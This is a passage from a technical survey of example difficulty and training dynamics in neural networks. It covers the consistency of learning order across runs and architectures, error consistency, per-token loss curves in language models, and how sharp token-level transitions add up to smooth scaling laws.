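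On every real dataset Hacohen and colleagues tested, different neural networks learned the examples in a similar order, but the data alone don't determine that order. They also trained AdaBoost, which adds simple classifiers one at a time and gives more weight to the examples that earlier ones misclassified. On CIFAR-10, its learning order had a correlation of only 0.35 with that of neural networks. When AdaBoost used features from a trained network instead of pixels, it became much more accurate, but the correlation fell to 0.05.

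### Noise between runs

The correlation of 0.99 is between averages over 13 networks, and averaging removes most of the differences between individual runs. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, examined those differences by training 40 copies of a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 and computing several difficulty scores in each run. The scores of hard examples varied more between runs than those of easy ones. But easy examples have scores so close together that a little noise changes their order, and most examples had no stable rank under any of the scores.

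Averaging over five runs, a common choice, left much of this noise. When Kwok and colleagues compared two separate sets of five runs, the median image moved 1,500 to 5,000 places in a ranking of 50,000 (3% to 10%), depending on the score, and 5% to 20% of the images switched between the easier and harder halves of the dataset.

A standard formula, due to Spearman and Brown, shows how such noise shrinks with more runs. If the scores from two single runs have a correlation of *r*, the averages from two sets of *n* runs have a correlation of

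$$\rho_n = \frac{n\,r}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

Toneva and colleagues' forgetting counts have an *r* of 0.892, from which the formula gives the 0.976 they found for groups of five. Applying the formula in reverse to Hacohen and colleagues' 0.99 gives about 0.88 for two single networks.

Even when two sets of scores have a correlation near 0.9, many examples fall in the harder half of one set and the easier half of the other. If the scores are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, the share of such examples is $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$. The table gives this share for forgetting counts and for the learning times measured by Maini and colleagues, which correlated at only 0.52 between seeds.

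| Runs averaged | Forgetting count: share changing halves | Learning time: share changing halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 33% |
| 5 | 7% | 18% |
| 10 | 5% | 13% |
| 20 | 3% | 9% |

Real scores aren't normally distributed, but the values for five runs lie within the range that Kwok and colleagues measured.

By the same calculation, a correlation of 0.892 means that about 60% of the examples in the hardest 5% of one run are also in the hardest 5% of another. With five runs on each side, the overlap rises to about 80%. Almost none of the rest fall in the easier half. One run is therefore enough to show that an example is among the harder ones, but not that it belongs in the hardest 5%.

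### One kind of difficulty or several

Kwok and colleagues also compared the scores with one another, after averaging over 40 runs. Every pair had a rank correlation above 0.6, and most correlations were much higher. In a principal component analysis, a single direction, to which all the scores contributed about equally, accounted for roughly 85% of the variation. Forgetting counts, the variance of the gradients with respect to the pixels, and two scores from earlier work accounted for most of the rest.

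A high correlation between a new score and one that takes more compute is less impressive because scores with no special connection also correlate. These correlations don't show that all difficulty is of one kind, because Kwok and colleagues scored only training examples. They suggest that difficulty on held-out examples may be a second dimension, which would fit the difference Baldock and colleagues found between prediction depths in training and on held-out images.

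Combining scores didn't solve the problem of noise, since rankings based on the shared direction varied between runs about as much as those from an average single score. Some pairs of scores, such as forgetting counts and learning times, also agreed more closely within one run than the averages would predict, because the same random variation in that run affects both. If an image is hard by both scores in the same run, the second score adds little independent evidence.

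### Differences between architectures

To find out whether difficulty depends on the architecture, Kwok and colleagues trained 20 copies each of several wider, narrower, deeper and shallower networks. For every image, they tested whether its average score differed between two architectures by more than the noise between runs. Most images had scores that depended on the model. Switching from ResNet to VGG changed the scores more than making a ResNet deeper. Network size explained little of the variation between architectures, since some networks of similar size also had considerably different scores.

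Kwok and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell ResNet-20 from VGG-16 using the difficulty scores from 20 runs, then tested it on 20 others. For most scores, the classifier made no errors when given only the eight images most sensitive to the architecture. With the eight least sensitive images, it did no better than guessing.

These results are compatible with the high correlations that Hacohen and colleagues found between architectures. A significance test with 20 or more runs can detect a small but consistent shift, and thousands of such shifts may hardly change the overall correlation. High correlations can also come mostly from the easiest and hardest images.

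### Images that every network gets right or wrong

Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, trained 13 versions of a network on ImageNet, varying the architecture, optimiser, learning rate, seed and other settings. All 13 classified the same 48.2% of the validation images correctly and the same 14.3% incorrectly. They then compared 11 models chosen to be as different as possible, including transformers and a network trained without labels. Of the images, 46.0% were "trivial" (at least 10 of the 11 models were right) and 11.5% were "impossible" (at least 10 were wrong). Wrong labels accounted for only a small part of the impossible images.

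They measured agreement by error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, define as

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which two networks are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance from their accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Among the 13 versions, κ was about 0.7, and changing the architecture lowered κ no more than allowing small random variations in the hardware's calculations did.

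A hypothetical example with similar proportions shows how trivial and impossible images raise κ. Two networks classify 200 images, and their results on the 76 intermediate images are independent.

| Images | Both right | Both wrong | Only the first right | Only the second right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 trivial | 96 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 28 impossible | 0 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| 76 intermediate | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 |

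Each network is right on 134 images, or 67%, so chance agreement is 0.67² + 0.33² = 0.558. They actually agree on 162 images, or 81%. This gives

$$\kappa = \frac{0.81-0.558}{1-0.558} = 0.57$$

On the 76 intermediate images alone, κ is 0.

Correlations in learning order rise in the same way. Suppose two networks both give the trivial images a learning-speed score of 1 and the impossible ones a score of 0, but each gives the intermediate images random scores between 0 and 1. Their scores then correlate at about 0.80. Hacohen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between two architectures on CIFAR-100, so those architectures could still disagree a lot about the intermediate images. Their correlation of 0.97 on ImageNet is much harder to explain this way.

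When Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible images from the validation set, κ fell sharply, in many cases to nearly zero. They conclude that architecture matters more than the original agreement suggests. Their test probably exaggerates the effect of architecture, because they chose which images to remove using the same networks they were comparing. Suppose three networks are each right on a random half of the images, so that κ is 0 for every pair. Removing the quarter of images that all three get right or all three get wrong lowers κ to -0.33. The bias is smaller with 11 or 13 networks, but it would be fairer to choose the images with one set of networks and measure agreement in another.

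The images that networks agree are trivial or impossible differ in ways people can see. People shown one of each picked the one that was easier for networks 81% of the time. Impossible images more often contained objects from several categories or showed their subject in an unusual way. However, people and networks don't necessarily find the same images hard. Geirhos and colleagues tested both on line drawings and on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. They found that the networks' errors matched people's little better than chance, while the networks agreed with one another more than people did.

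### Making a network nearly linear

Changing the architecture changes many things at once. The rescaling that George and colleagues used in the experiment described earlier changes only how much the network's internal features can adapt during training. It replaces the network's output $f_\theta$ with

$$f_\theta^\alpha(x) = f_{\theta_0}(x) + \alpha\big(f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta_0}(x)\big)$$

where $\theta_0$ are the starting parameters. With α = 1 this is the ordinary network. With α = 100, a change in the parameters has 100 times its usual effect on the output, so the network can fit the data while its parameters hardly move. Over such short distances the output is almost a linear function of the parameters, and the features stay as they were at the start.

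The learning rate has to shrink to η/α² to keep the output change per step the same. The gradient is α times larger, so the parameters move by an amount proportional to η/α, and the output, which is scaled by α, changes by an amount proportional to η. Even so, the nearly linear copy learned more slowly and trained for 1,000 epochs instead of 200. At the same epoch, the ordinary copy would be ahead on almost everything, so George and colleagues compared the copies at equal average training loss. Suppose that at an average loss of 1.0, the ordinary copy has a loss of 0.4 on easy examples and 1.6 on hard ones, and the other copy has 0.7 and 1.3. Both have made the same overall progress, but the ordinary copy has made more of it on the easy examples.

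The groups with high and low consistency scores differed in this way, but their order was the same in both copies. When 15% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, both copies at first learned only the correctly labelled images, while their loss on the mislabelled ones rose. The ordinary copy began to memorise wrong labels when its loss on correctly labelled images had fallen to 1.25, and the nearly linear copy began earlier, at 1.5. Methods that identify wrong labels by their high early loss therefore depend partly on how ordinary networks train, and would probably work less well on nearly linear ones.

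Which examples are easy also depends on misleading patterns in the data. In a set of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women were blond but only 2% of the men. Early in training, the nearly linear copy was more accurate on examples that broke this pattern, when compared at equal accuracy on examples that fitted it.

George and colleagues show that the order in which examples are learned can reverse completely, but only in a simple model built for the purpose. The model predicts numbers instead of classes, and each example depends on its own parameter. If $\mu_i$ is the squared size of input *i* and $y_i$ is its target, the learning speed is proportional to $\mu_i$ in linear training and roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\mu_i}\,y_i$ in ordinary training from small starting values. If one example has μ = 4 and y = 0.5 and another has μ = 1 and y = 4, linear training learns the first about four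 times as fast as the second. Ordinary training reverses that ratio, so which example is harder depends on how the model trains.

### Tests on larger language models

Most of the experiments above used small image classifiers. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, tested language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. They define an example's learned step as the earliest step after which the model's preference for the better answer stays above a fixed threshold. They measured it for 300 held-out pairs in 40 runs, training four models on ten random subsets of the data each, and report that the pairs were learned in a consistent order across runs and models. The models never trained on these pairs, so the order can't come from when each pair appeared in training.

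Model size still affected which examples were useful. Gao and colleagues sorted the training data from easy to hard and estimated that the best results came from using the easiest 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters and the easiest 81% for one with 14 billion. Models may therefore share an order of difficulty but differ in how hard an example can be and still be useful to them, much as ResNet-50 went on to learn images that AlexNet could not.

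For pretraining, the closest evidence concerns tasks and average behaviour. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, followed 91 simple tasks, such as copying a word or naming a capital city, in models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They recorded the first checkpoint at which each model passed 80% accuracy on each task. The orders in which models learned the tasks had an average rank correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs of models. But the correlations dropped substantially when the threshold was a fraction of each model's own best accuracy. Tasks that a model never learned were tied for last place, so failures common to both models raise the correlation, just as impossible images raise κ. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, also found that word predictions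 change in similar ways in very different models.

Seeds usually have a modest effect on such broad patterns. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares repeated runs of small Pythia models by how much different kinds of text contributed to learning at each stage. Changing only the starting parameters made little difference, and changing the order of the data made somewhat more. One run of the 410-million-parameter model behaved quite differently from the others, so a study of that run alone would have been misleading.

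How much trained language models agree on which examples are hard depends on the test. In *RELIC* (2025), which tests whether models can tell if a string follows a given grammar, most models found the same strings hard, but two small versions of GPT-4.1 tended to disagree with the rest. On 58 word puzzles, *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an average rank correlation of 0.457 between seven models. Correlations between small and large models of the same family were modest, so the larger models did not simply solve the same puzzles better.

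To avoid relying on one model, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, rank examples using the answers of thousands of language models and item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the method gives each model an ability *a* and each question a difficulty *b*, and sets the probability of a correct answer to $1/(1+e^{-(a-b)})$. This removes the noise of individual models, but it assumes that the order of difficulty is the same for every model, so it hides any real differences between them. Such rankings may also go out of date. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, found that difficulty estimates based on models' performance became a worse guide as a model improved through further training, while human ratings remained useful.

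### What each kind of claim needs

Claims about single examples need the most runs. Anyone who wants to show that a particular image is mislabelled, or to delete the hardest 5% of a dataset, should average scores over at least ten seeds and report how much each example's score varies. Even then, some examples near the cut-off will cross it when the networks are retrained, so it is worth training a second set to count them. Scores from a single run are safe only for picking extreme examples for a person to check.

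Comparisons between large groups of examples need fewer runs, because much of the noise in individual scores averages out within a group. A few seeds are still necessary, since an unusual run can shift the scores of a whole group.

Researchers need to test several architectures, preferably with different training methods, to claim that examples are hard in general and not just for one kind of network. *Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (2026) does part of this by averaging its training scores over three models with ten seeds each. Averages suit a claim about the data, but showing that two models differ requires separate scores for each and a test on examples of intermediate difficulty, where differences can show.

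The choice of score matters more for detecting differences between models than for roughly ranking examples by difficulty. Area under the margin, which Kwok and colleagues computed from probabilities instead of logits, worked better for detecting these differences than average loss or accuracy, because it varied little between runs and kept more information about the network's output. Claims about generalisation need held-out scores, which exclude the effect of memorisation.

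## Learning curves of single tokens in language models

Most of the scores above come from image classifiers, which train on the same examples many times, with one correct label for each. A language model trains on billions of tokens, often only once or a few times each, and many contexts have more than one plausible next token. Researchers can still record a curve for each token in its context, but they need different definitions of learning and forgetting.

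### What changes when the example is a token

Studies of single tokens follow samples of about 5,000 to a million tokens, because a full training set is too large to track. The training set of Chang and colleagues is small by current standards, at 5.1 billion tokens, but a trajectory matrix covering all of it at their 222 checkpoints would have over a trillion cells per run. The samples usually come from text outside the training data, so memorisation of the example plays no part.

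Even a perfect model often fails to predict the next token. If *q* is the true distribution of the next token in some context and *p* is the model's, the average loss in that context is

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\big[-\ln p(w)\big] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_w q(w)\ln\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}$$

No model can remove the entropy term $H(q)$. The KL divergence is the extra loss due to the model's errors, and is zero only when *p* equals *q*. If four continuations are equally likely, a perfect model has a loss of 1.39 nats (2 bits) on whichever one appears. If the text continues with a word whose true probability is 0.001, the perfect model's loss is 6.9 nats, and a model with a lower loss on that word is giving it too much probability. So no fixed loss marks a token as learned, and a lower loss on a single token isn't always better.

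### Fitting a curve to surprisal

Chang and colleagues trained five models with 124 million parameters, each with its own starting parameters and data order. Surprisal on a single token fluctuates during training, so they fitted a smoothed curve with 25 straight segments to each token's surprisal, using the logarithm of the training step as the horizontal axis. They then computed five measures for each token.

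| Measure | Definition | Correlation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Final surprisal | Mean surprisal over the last quarter of training | 0.98 |
| Variability within a run | Standard deviation of surprisal over the last quarter | 0.65 |
| Age of acquisition | Log of the step at which the fitted curve first gets halfway from chance to its own minimum | 0.84 |
| Forgettability | Sum of all the rises along the fitted curve | 0.79 |
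| Variability between runs | Mean squared distance between the fitted curves of different runs | 0.80 |

(The last correlation compares sets of three runs out of the five. Any two such sets share at least one run, so the figure is probably too high.)

Suppose a fitted curve starts at chance, 15.6 bits, falls to 5, rises to 8 and ends at 3. Its forgettability is 3 bits, the size of the rise from 5 to 8. The curve passes the halfway mark, 9.3 bits, on its first descent, so the later rise does not affect the age of acquisition. By contrast, Maini and colleagues define learning time as the point in training when the network gets the example right and continues to do so from then on.

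The curves are very similar across runs. For the median token, the curve from a second run was closer to the curve from the first than 99.93% of other tokens' curves were. Some of this similarity arises only because each token has its own typical level of surprisal, but the correlations for age of acquisition and forgettability show that the timing of learning and the size of the rises also recur. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, also found similar curves across seeds when they fitted a single S-shaped step, upward or downward, to each token's curve.

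Chang and colleagues used a different data order in each of their five runs, so a sudden drop that recurs in all five can't be due to a particular batch. The mix of text was also the same throughout training. They conclude that some learning becomes possible only after the model has learned something else, though they don't identify what depends on what.

### Which tokens models learn early and keep

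Chang and colleagues then tried to predict the five measures from features of the text, of which the two most useful were the token's frequency and its 5-gram probability. An *n*-gram model predicts each token from the *n* − 1 tokens before it, by counting how often each sequence occurs in the training data. A unigram model therefore uses only frequency, while a 5-gram model uses the previous four tokens, or fewer if the sequence never occurs. The table gives the share of variation that a linear regression explains.

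| Features | Final surprisal | Variability within a run | Age of acquisition | Forgettability | Variability between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency alone | 26.8% | 24.8% | 76.3% | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Added by 5-gram probability | 32.5% | 5.0% | 0.1% | 14.9% | 4.2% |
| All six features | 61.2% | 31.5% | 78.1% | 27.2% | 28.1% |

Models learn frequent tokens earlier, predict them better, and are less likely to get worse at them later. But the strong link between frequency and age of acquisition follows partly from how age of acquisition is defined. The halfway mark is never below 7.8 bits, or a probability of about 0.0045, so any token that makes up more than about 1 in 220 tokens of text will pass it as soon as the model has learned token frequencies, before it uses context.

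The definition can also make a token look learned when it isn't. Chang and colleagues examined 122 tokens that were in both the lowest 1% by 5-gram probability and the earliest 1% by acquisition. Of these, 96% never got more than 5% better than chance. They counted as learned early only because the halfway mark depends on each token's own minimum, which for these tokens was barely below the starting point.

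The other four features were the length of the context, the frequency of its words, the variety of contexts in which the token appears, and the token's part of speech. Each added less than 3 percentage points to the variation explained in any measure. Tokens in longer contexts had lower surprisal but were learned later and forgotten more, perhaps because what a model learns about a very specific context applies to little else. When a word consisted of several tokens, those after the first reached low surprisal but had high forgettability. Nearly three quarters of the variation in forgettability remained unexplained.

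### Falling, flat and rising tokens

To find out whether these patterns depend on model size, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, followed 102,350 tokens from 50 books in OPT, a family of language models from Meta. Their models had between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, with 18 to 36 checkpoints each. They measured perplexity, which for a single token is $e^{\ell}$, or one divided by the token's probability. From a chosen starting checkpoint *j*, they fitted a straight line to the perplexity relative to its starting value:

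$$\frac{\text{PPL}_i}{\text{PPL}_j} = \alpha + \beta\,(i-j)$$

A token is "upward" if β is significantly above zero and "downward" if it is significantly below. It is "stagnated" if it shows no trend and both its first and last values lie within 5% of its average. Only about 60% of the tokens met any of these criteria.

Xia and colleagues call stagnated tokens "already learned" and upward ones "forgetting", but their test doesn't show that a token was learned or forgotten. For example, a token whose perplexity stays at 10,000 also counts as stagnated. Most stagnated tokens were prepositions, determiners, punctuation and continuations of words, so "learned" is probably right for many of them. As training went on, the stagnated share grew and the other two shrank. Tokens that were stagnated in the 1.3-billion-parameter model were also stagnated in larger ones, but smaller models were still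 improving on tokens that had stagnated in the largest model.

The tokens whose perplexity rises are more surprising. If no token had a real trend and the noise were independent between checkpoints, a two-sided test at the 5% level would label about 2.5% of tokens as rising, and noise that carries over between checkpoints would add more. Xia and colleagues picked the tokens whose perplexity rose in the 1.3-billion-parameter model after the first 10% of training. In larger models, perplexity on the same tokens first rose and then fell, which noise in the one model can't explain. The curves of different models nearly coincided when plotted against each model's overall perplexity instead of its training computation. The main exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter model, in which perplexity on these tokens kept rising.

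In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) sorted tokens by the change in their loss and its final level. They trained TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters, on another 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. After every billion tokens, they measured the loss on about 320,000 validation tokens. They fitted a straight line to each token's losses and used the difference between the line's two ends as the change in loss.

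| Class | Change along the fitted line | Final loss | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| High to low | Falls by more than 0.2 | Any | 26% |
| Low to high | Rises by more than 0.2 | Any | 12% |
| Low throughout | 0.2 or less either way | At or below average | 51% |
| High throughout | 0.2 or less either way | Above average | 11% |

This separates tokens with flat loss curves that the model predicts well from those it predicts badly, a distinction that Lin and colleagues say Xia and colleagues missed. Lin and colleagues suggest that the badly predicted tokens are probably unpredictable by nature. A flat curve alone can't establish this, since the model might instead lack the ability to predict them.

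The names of the first two classes are misleading. A token whose loss falls from 8.0 to 7.7 is classed as "high to low", though its final probability is only 0.05%. One whose loss rises from 0.1 to 0.35 is classed as "low to high", though its final probability is 70%. A token that the model learns and then forgets can end up in one of the flat classes, because a straight-line fit doesn't show the dip in its loss.

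The shares also come from a model that had already been trained extensively. Half the tokens had a low loss throughout because TinyLlama could predict them before the experiment began. In a model with random initial parameters, almost every token starts with a high loss. The four percentages are therefore not general facts about text, although they led Lin and colleagues to a method of training only on selected tokens.

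Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measure how far rises and falls in loss cancel in the average:

$$I = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i \Delta\ell_i\right|}{\sum_i |\Delta\ell_i|}$$

where $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change in the loss of token *i* between two checkpoints. *I* is 0 if all the losses move in the same direction and 1 if the rises and falls cancel completely. Between checkpoints 2 and 3 of the invented matrix, it is 0.96.

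In models with 14 to 472 million parameters, *I* rose from about 0.5 to 0.95 early in training, around when the average loss begins to fall much more slowly. When the average is falling, rises make up *I*/2 of all the movement, so their share grew from 25% to 47.5%. Meanwhile, the average size of the changes fell only from 0.75 to 0.5, so more of the slowdown came from rises and falls cancelling out than from smaller changes. Random fluctuations also cancel out, and Mircea and colleagues found less interference over longer intervals, so not all of the 47.5% reflects lasting rises.

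### Phases that follow n-gram statistics

The predictions of language models resemble those of n-gram models early in training, and the best match changes as training continues. The models of Chang and colleagues matched plain word frequency most closely around step 1,000, then 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models in that order.

Michaelov and colleagues tested how general this is. They used 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including Mamba and RWKV, two architectures that process text differently from transformers. At each checkpoint they recorded the log-probability of 77,999 words in sentences that none of the models had trained on. They then fitted a regression with three predictors:

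$$\ln p_{\text{model}}(w) \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln p_{1}(w) + \beta_2 \ln p_{5}(w) + \beta_3\, s(w)$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_5$ are the word's unigram and 5-gram probabilities, and $s$ is its semantic similarity to the context. To compute $s$, they took a fixed vector for each word from a separate model, averaged the vectors of the context words, and calculated the cosine between that average and the word's own vector. "Pilot" would score higher after a sentence about airports than after one about cooking. They put all the variables on the same scale so that the coefficients could be compared.

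The coefficients changed in the same three phases in every model. First, the frequency coefficient rose sharply and the similarity coefficient rose with it, while the 5-gram coefficient dipped slightly below zero. Next, the frequency coefficient fell and the 5-gram coefficient rose. Finally, all three levelled off. The frequency coefficient stayed positive to the end, so the models still gave common words more probability than the 5-gram statistics justified. The shift from frequency to 5-grams went further in larger models. Larger Pythia models generally went through the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of the two GPT-2 models went through them later than the smaller one.

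Michaelov and colleagues report that these three predictors explain up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions. The share peaks when frequency has its greatest influence and the models have learned little else. It then falls sharply, to not much more than half in the largest models. It falls most in the models that go on to do best on standard tests, which suggests that the regression leaves out most of what makes them better. The Mamba and RWKV models were also small and trained on only about 2 billion tokens, so their agreement with transformers covers only early training.

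A regression on log-probabilities can overstate how alike two models are, because it uses only the probability of the word that occurred and ignores differences of scale. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, give the example of two unigram models whose surprisals would correlate almost perfectly even though one model is more confident than the other. They instead measured the KL divergence between the full predicted distributions of Pythia models with different seeds, using 4,662 tokens, five seeds and five sizes up to 410 million parameters.

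The models' similarity hardly changed until about step 16. They then became much more alike until step 256, as they all learned word frequencies. From there until about step 2,000 they became much less alike, as they began to use context. After that the larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest ones hardly did. On rare tokens, the models ended up less alike than before training, even though their average loss on those tokens had fallen. Trott's *How a model got its weights* describes a similar sequence in how strongly Pythia models prefer "I gave him the ball" to "I gave the ball to him". Models trained from different seeds converged, then drifted apart for a while, and the larger ones converged again.

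These phases also matter for studies of more specific abilities. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) follows the log-probability of inflected words in Pythia and Olmo 3. It reports that Pythia starts learning word forms at a first turning point, at or before 100 million tokens. In both families the word forms mature between 1 billion and 100 billion tokens, after a second turning point. But 100 million tokens is only about step 50 in Pythia, when models are just learning which words are common. A rise in the probability of an inflected word at that stage may have little to do with its ending. Comparing it with an equally common word that has the wrong ending would help to separate learning the ending from learning how common the word is.

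### Forgetting or correction

A rise in a token's loss may mean that the model has lost an ability, or that it has stopped relying on a simple rule that happened to give the right answer. Chang and colleagues note that when a model "forgets" a token in their sense, its predictions may still match text better overall than before.

Suppose an article about sheep farming contains the word "New". An early model that uses only the previous word gives "York" a high probability of coming next, while a later model uses the whole article to predict the next word.

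| Next word | True probability | Early model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Zealand" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| "York" | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| One other word | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Average loss | | 2.16 | 0.39 |

If the article does continue with "York", the loss on that token rises from 0.51 to 3.00, even though the later model is perfect. This happens in one of every 20 such contexts. Such rises are unavoidable because the probabilities in a context must add up to 1, so a model can't raise one without lowering others. The interference that Mircea and colleagues measured therefore doesn't show that models are losing abilities, since their formula counts a correction and a real loss of ability in the same way.

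The average loss over many tokens in similar contexts can show why the loss on "York" rose, which the curve of that one token can't. If the average fell, the model corrected a rule. If the average also rose, the model became worse at that kind of context. The contexts have to be chosen without regard to which word came next or whether its loss rose, because the average over tokens selected for rising loss will rise in either case.

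Fehlauer and colleagues provide a rough version of this test. They grouped tokens by frequency and by part of speech, and the average loss in each group fell almost continuously. This is evidence against broad declines in ability, but averaging over such large groups could hide a decline confined to a few kinds of context.

A second measurement compares the model's full predictions with those of the simple rule. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) tracks the KL divergence between models and n-gram statistics. The divergence reaches a minimum early in training, first for unigrams and then for bigrams, before rising again, so the models adopt these rules and later move away from them. Moving away from a rule isn't necessarily an improvement, so this measurement works best together with the average loss.

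The regression by Chang and colleagues also fits the idea of correction. Among equally common tokens, those with a low 5-gram probability had higher forgettability. A frequency rule would overpredict these tokens, such as "the" where the preceding words make it unlikely, so we expect their loss to rise once the model starts using those words to make its predictions.

Xia and colleagues found a clearer case in machine-generated text. They generated passages by subtracting the probabilities of a 30-billion-parameter model from those of a 125-million-parameter one, which selected words that the small model rated as more likely than the large one did. The passages were grammatical but often made little sense, such as one that began by calling it fortunate that the day "wasn't all that great". The smallest model's perplexity on these passages fell throughout training, while the 1.3-billion-parameter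 model's fell at first and then rose. The selection method guarantees that the 30-billion-parameter model ends up with a high perplexity, but it does not guarantee this fall and rise in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which was not used to generate the passages. The rise is probably an improvement, since the passages are poor examples of real text.

The rising tokens that Xia and colleagues found in real books are harder to explain. Those rises came after the first 10% of training, or about 30 billion tokens, long after models stop relying mainly on word frequency. The model might have been correcting rules more complicated than that. Xia and colleagues found no pattern in the tokens' parts of speech or positions, and they don't explain why larger models later recovered. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) reports a similar rise and recovery on artificial text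 generated from simple n-gram statistics. It attributes the recovery to in-context learning, in which a model works out from a long passage what kind of text it is reading. That explanation may not apply to books, whose words don't follow such simple statistics.

The word "forgetting" is more accurate for passages that a model trained on and could once recite. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) breaks down the loss curves of memorised sequences in Pythia by training step and by parameter. It finds that when a sequence has many copies in the training data, updates on other text pull the parameters in conflicting directions and cause the model to forget it. This would explain why the model needs so many copies to memorise the sequence.

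## How single-token transitions add up to a smooth loss curve

The average loss of a language model falls so regularly that a short formula describes it:

$$L(x) = E + k\,x^{-\alpha}$$

Here $x$ is the number of training steps, the amount of training data or the size of the model. $E$ is the loss that remains however large $x$ gets, and $k$ and α are constants. In this power law, every doubling of $x$ reduces $L - E$ by the same fraction. Researchers call such relationships scaling laws. One explanation is that they are sums of many sudden drops in the loss on single tokens.

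### Skills learned in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that networks learn in indivisible units, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, or a skill such as continuing a numbered list. Their model assumes that a network has either learned a quantum or not, that it learns the most useful quanta first, and that the *k*-th most useful one matters for a share of tokens $p_k$ proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. If each token needs only one quantum, and learning it always lowers the loss by the same amount, the remaining loss after *n* quanta is proportional to the share of tokens whose quantum is still missing:

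$$L_n - L_\infty \;\propto\; \sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \;\propto\; n^{-\alpha}$$

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to model size, and the loss falls with size as a power law with exponent α. Michaud and colleagues also assume that a quantum needed half as often takes twice as long to learn. The exponent for training steps is then α/(α+1), so an α of 0.4 gives exponents of 0.4 for parameters and 0.29 for steps.

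They tested the idea on artificial data with 500 tasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. In each task, the network gets 100 random bits and has to determine whether three particular bits contain an odd number of 1s. On each task, the loss stayed flat, then dropped and levelled off. The network learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss fell smoothly as a power law.

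*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) measured the smoothing in a similar experiment with 64 tasks. The drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the drop in loss on the median task.

Parity tasks suit the theory unusually well because partial knowledge doesn't lower the loss. A network that uses only two of the three bits can't do better than guessing. In language, though, partial knowledge often does lower the loss. For example, a model can predict the next word better once it has narrowed the options to nouns.

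In mathematical models, gradient descent itself can produce sharp transitions. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024), a network learns its skills one at a time if the time each takes to go from 5% to 95% complete is shorter than the time between the start of one skill and the start of the next. *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* proves that, in a model with hierarchical data, a series of sharp transitions adds up to a power law.

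When a skill is learned depends on more than its frequency. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. It proposes an alternative in which skills are learned one after another. With an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, the *n*-th skill is then learned after a time proportional to *n*, however rare it is. The exponent for steps then equals the exponent for parameters, so in the example above it is 0.4 instead of 0.29.

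Skills can also depend on one another, which the quantization model doesn't account for. Minniti and colleagues trained networks on pairs of tasks in which one builds on the other. When the two were about equally common, the networks learned the simpler task first. When the more complex task was five times as common, they mostly learned it first, apparently without using the simpler one.

### Tokens that depend on one skill or several

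Michaud and colleagues borrow two terms from genetics, calling a token monogenic if its prediction depends on a single quantum and polygenic if it depends on several. The loss should drop once on a monogenic token and several times on a polygenic one.

Minniti and colleagues produced a polygenic case in which the height of the step can be calculated exactly. The answer to each task is 0 if two hidden bits are both 1, and 1 otherwise. One bit is specific to the task and the other is shared with other tasks. A network that predicts only from how often each answer occurs has a loss of 0.81 bits. Once it can compute the task-specific bit, it can predict the answer with certainty whenever that bit is 0, which is half the time. In the other half, the answer depends entirely on the shared bit and the loss is 1 bit, so the average loss is 0.5 bits. On one task, the loss paused near 0.5 before the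 network learned the shared bit, and then collapsed.

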